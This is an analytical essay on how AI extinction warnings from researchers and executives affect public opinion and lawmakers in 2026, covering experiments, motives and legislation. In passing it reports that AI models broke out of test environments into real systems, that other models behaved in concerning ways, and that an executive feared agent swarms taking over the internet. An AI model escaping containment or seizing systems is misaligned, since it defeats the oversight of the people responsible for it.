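Experiments can separate the effect of a warning from the effects of other events in the same month, which polls can't do. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described harms it already causes, or emphasised its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various risks.

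The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which most participants considered the bigger problem anyway. This is evidence against a common complaint from AI ethics researchers, that talk of extinction takes attention away from people whom AI is hurting now. But it addresses only part of the complaint, because Hoes and Gilardi measured readers' concern, not how editors, legislators or donors divide their time and money. Front pages and Senate hearings are limited, so talk of extinction could still displace present harms there even if readers worry about both.

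At the Harvard event in March 2026, the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70% among the 89 people whose answers before and after could be matched. They had chosen to spend an evening hearing about AI risk, and their starting median was ten times that of AI researchers. There was no comparison group, and they gave their second answers while the speakers' arguments were fresh. The result shows that a sympathetic audience can become more alarmed in an evening, but it is little evidence about anyone else. Field's randomly assigned readings, by contrast, had no clear effect.

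Extinction may not be the most persuasive subject. In a message test with 1,063 people, it was the weakest theme. The spread of Coxon's post, which Lambert attributes partly to the fact that "fear sells", seems to be evidence against this. But people share things that shock them without being persuaded, so the most viral message about AI may well not be the most convincing.

None of these experiments varied the speaker. To measure the effect of a speaker's name, researchers would have to give people the same words under different names, as Huber and colleagues did with the finance paper. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on AI risk. The claim that Hinton's reputation makes his warning more persuasive is plausible, but it remains untested, and so does the same claim about LeCun's reassurance.

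The classic experiment of this kind was partly about another dangerous technology. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students articles on four topics, including whether a practical atomic submarine could be built. Some students read that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had written the submarine article, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across the four topics, a net 23% of students moved towards the article's position when they trusted the source and about 7% when they didn't. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared. The students remembered the arguments but had apparently stopped connecting them with the source.

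If the influence of a trusted source faded with AI warnings as it did in Hovland and Weiss's experiment, a famous name would mostly change opinions in the short term, and any lasting change would depend on the argument. But Hovland and Weiss compared a trusted source with a distrusted one, not a Nobel laureate with an unknown researcher. Their students also read each article only once, whereas Hinton has been repeating his warning for years, and each interview reminds people that the warning is his.

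Researchers could run a modern version by putting different names on a few of Coxon's sentences and on one of LeCun's reassurances, then asking readers for their opinions immediately and again a month later. They would need about 1,600 readers for each version to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points between two names, and a commercial pollster could easily recruit that many.

### Are the warnings marketing?

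Hubinger's post appeared when Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. According to Axios, many people saw it as either a blunder or a "calculated dose of fear marketing". The marketing theory is that the post might appeal to investors because a product capable of killing everyone must be extremely powerful, and a company willing to admit the danger seems unusually honest.

The theory fits Coxon badly. He resigned two months before any of his equity would have vested, and told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He had anticipated the charge in his original posts, writing that executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the press but express fear in private. Giving up the money makes it hard to believe that he was helping to sell the shares,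 though he did gain a great deal of attention, and the sacrifice doesn't make him right about AI.

Hubinger is a less clear case because he still works at Anthropic. Even so, saying publicly that the company has no plan for its biggest problem seems unlikely to attract shareholders. Boak reported that on 14 September, after Amodei and Altman had called for slower development, the prospect alarmed technology investors and stocks slipped. Trump, mocking the business sense of the two men, asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. That is also a fair question for anyone who thinks the warnings are a sales pitch.

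One answer is Gebru's theory of regulatory capture, in which the companies expect to write the rules themselves and to survive them more easily than smaller rivals. That could be true of the executives' proposals, but it explains much less about a statement such as Hubinger's, in which he proposed no rules and criticised his own employer.

Lambert thinks Coxon is sincere and that a substantial group of laboratory employees agree with him, but he finds many of them out of touch. He says his friends elsewhere in the field commonly agree that people at these companies work with "a religious energy". They bet on AI early and were repeatedly right, which makes them confident about predictions that go far beyond anything they have tested. Lambert considers the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing, and expects AI's help with its own development to bring diminishing returns.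 If he is right, senior staff may worry more, as Marks says they do, because they have spent longer in that environment rather than because they know more. They may also worry more because they have seen more, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is correct without seeing the same things.

Those who reassure the public have interests as well. Huang's company sells the chips, LeCun's is building an alternative to the models he criticises, and Trump takes credit for an economy that a slowdown in AI would hurt. Most Americans already seem to take such motives into account. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. An executive's warning may therefore persuade people mainly when it appears to go against the executive's interests, and a reassurance may not persuade them at all.

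### Lawmakers and their experts

ChatGPT had already made politicians interested in AI when Hinton resigned in 2023. In April, before Hinton had spoken out, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced that he was working on AI legislation. Altman and Marcus testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May, and Bengio in July. The hearings show that senators wanted to hear from prominent researchers. But Congress passed no law on catastrophic risk afterwards, and it would probably have held hearings on ChatGPT even if Hinton had stayed.

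California's SB 1047 is a better test, because famous researchers campaigned on both sides of a specific bill. It would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against mass-casualty disasters. Hinton and Bengio publicly supported it in 2024, and State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, used their endorsements to promote it. LeCun opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li, who created ImageNet. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. The same day, he named Li as one of the experts who would help the state develop a different approach.

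The endorsements may have helped the bill pass the legislature, and Li's opposition may have contributed to Newsom's decision to reject it. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had also objected to the bill, and Newsom had his own reasons not to annoy one of his state's largest industries. Since there were laureates on both sides, he could have cited a distinguished scientist in support of either decision.

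The same pattern appeared in Washington in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders convened a briefing for senators on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. A photograph accompanying Ma's article shows Hinton addressing the briefing at the Capitol on 16 September. Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence by the time Axios reported his plans for the briefing, so Hinton didn't need to persuade him. On 14 September, Trump telephoned Huang, who was recording a podcast, and the two agreed that there was too much alarmism about AI. Politicians on both sides seem to choose authorities who already agree with them. An eminent researcher can still help such a politician by making a proposal look respectable to undecided colleagues.

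By early October Coxon had also become a witness, repeating his warning at a New York City Council hearing that Lenta.ru reported in Russia (*Экс-сотрудник Anthropic предупредил об угрозе вымирания человечества из-за ИИ*, 2026). The council would have had no reason to invite him a month earlier. He had won no prizes in the meantime, so in his case the attention came before the official hearing.

Other politicians called for action that month. Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted mandatory safeguards and testing, according to Common Dreams, and *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) describes a week in which American lawmakers, laboratory staff and the European Union all asked for limits. Coxon and Hubinger may have influenced these calls, but so may several other events. During the summer OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their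 models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. On 17 September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour, according to PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026). Voters were also angry about jobs, electricity bills and data centres, and the midterm elections were less than two months away.

Amodei gave his reasons in an essay published on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. According to Boak, he cited AI's growing ability to build its successors and the attack on Hugging Face, and feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He might have written the essay without Coxon, or Coxon might have made it impossible for him to stay silent. His stated reasons suggest that these developments prompted the essay, but an executive has little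 incentive to admit that a former employee pressured him into writing it.

Researchers could learn more by counting how often legislators' speeches, committee reports and the findings at the start of bills refer to a named scientist, and how often to a particular incident, in each week of 2026. If references to Hugging Face were already increasing in August, that would suggest the incidents had more influence, while a jump on 9 September in references to Hubinger's 10% would suggest the warning did. Researchers would also need to check each legislator's earlier votes on AI, because a senator who quotes Hinton in support of a bill may have drafted it long before hearing him speak.
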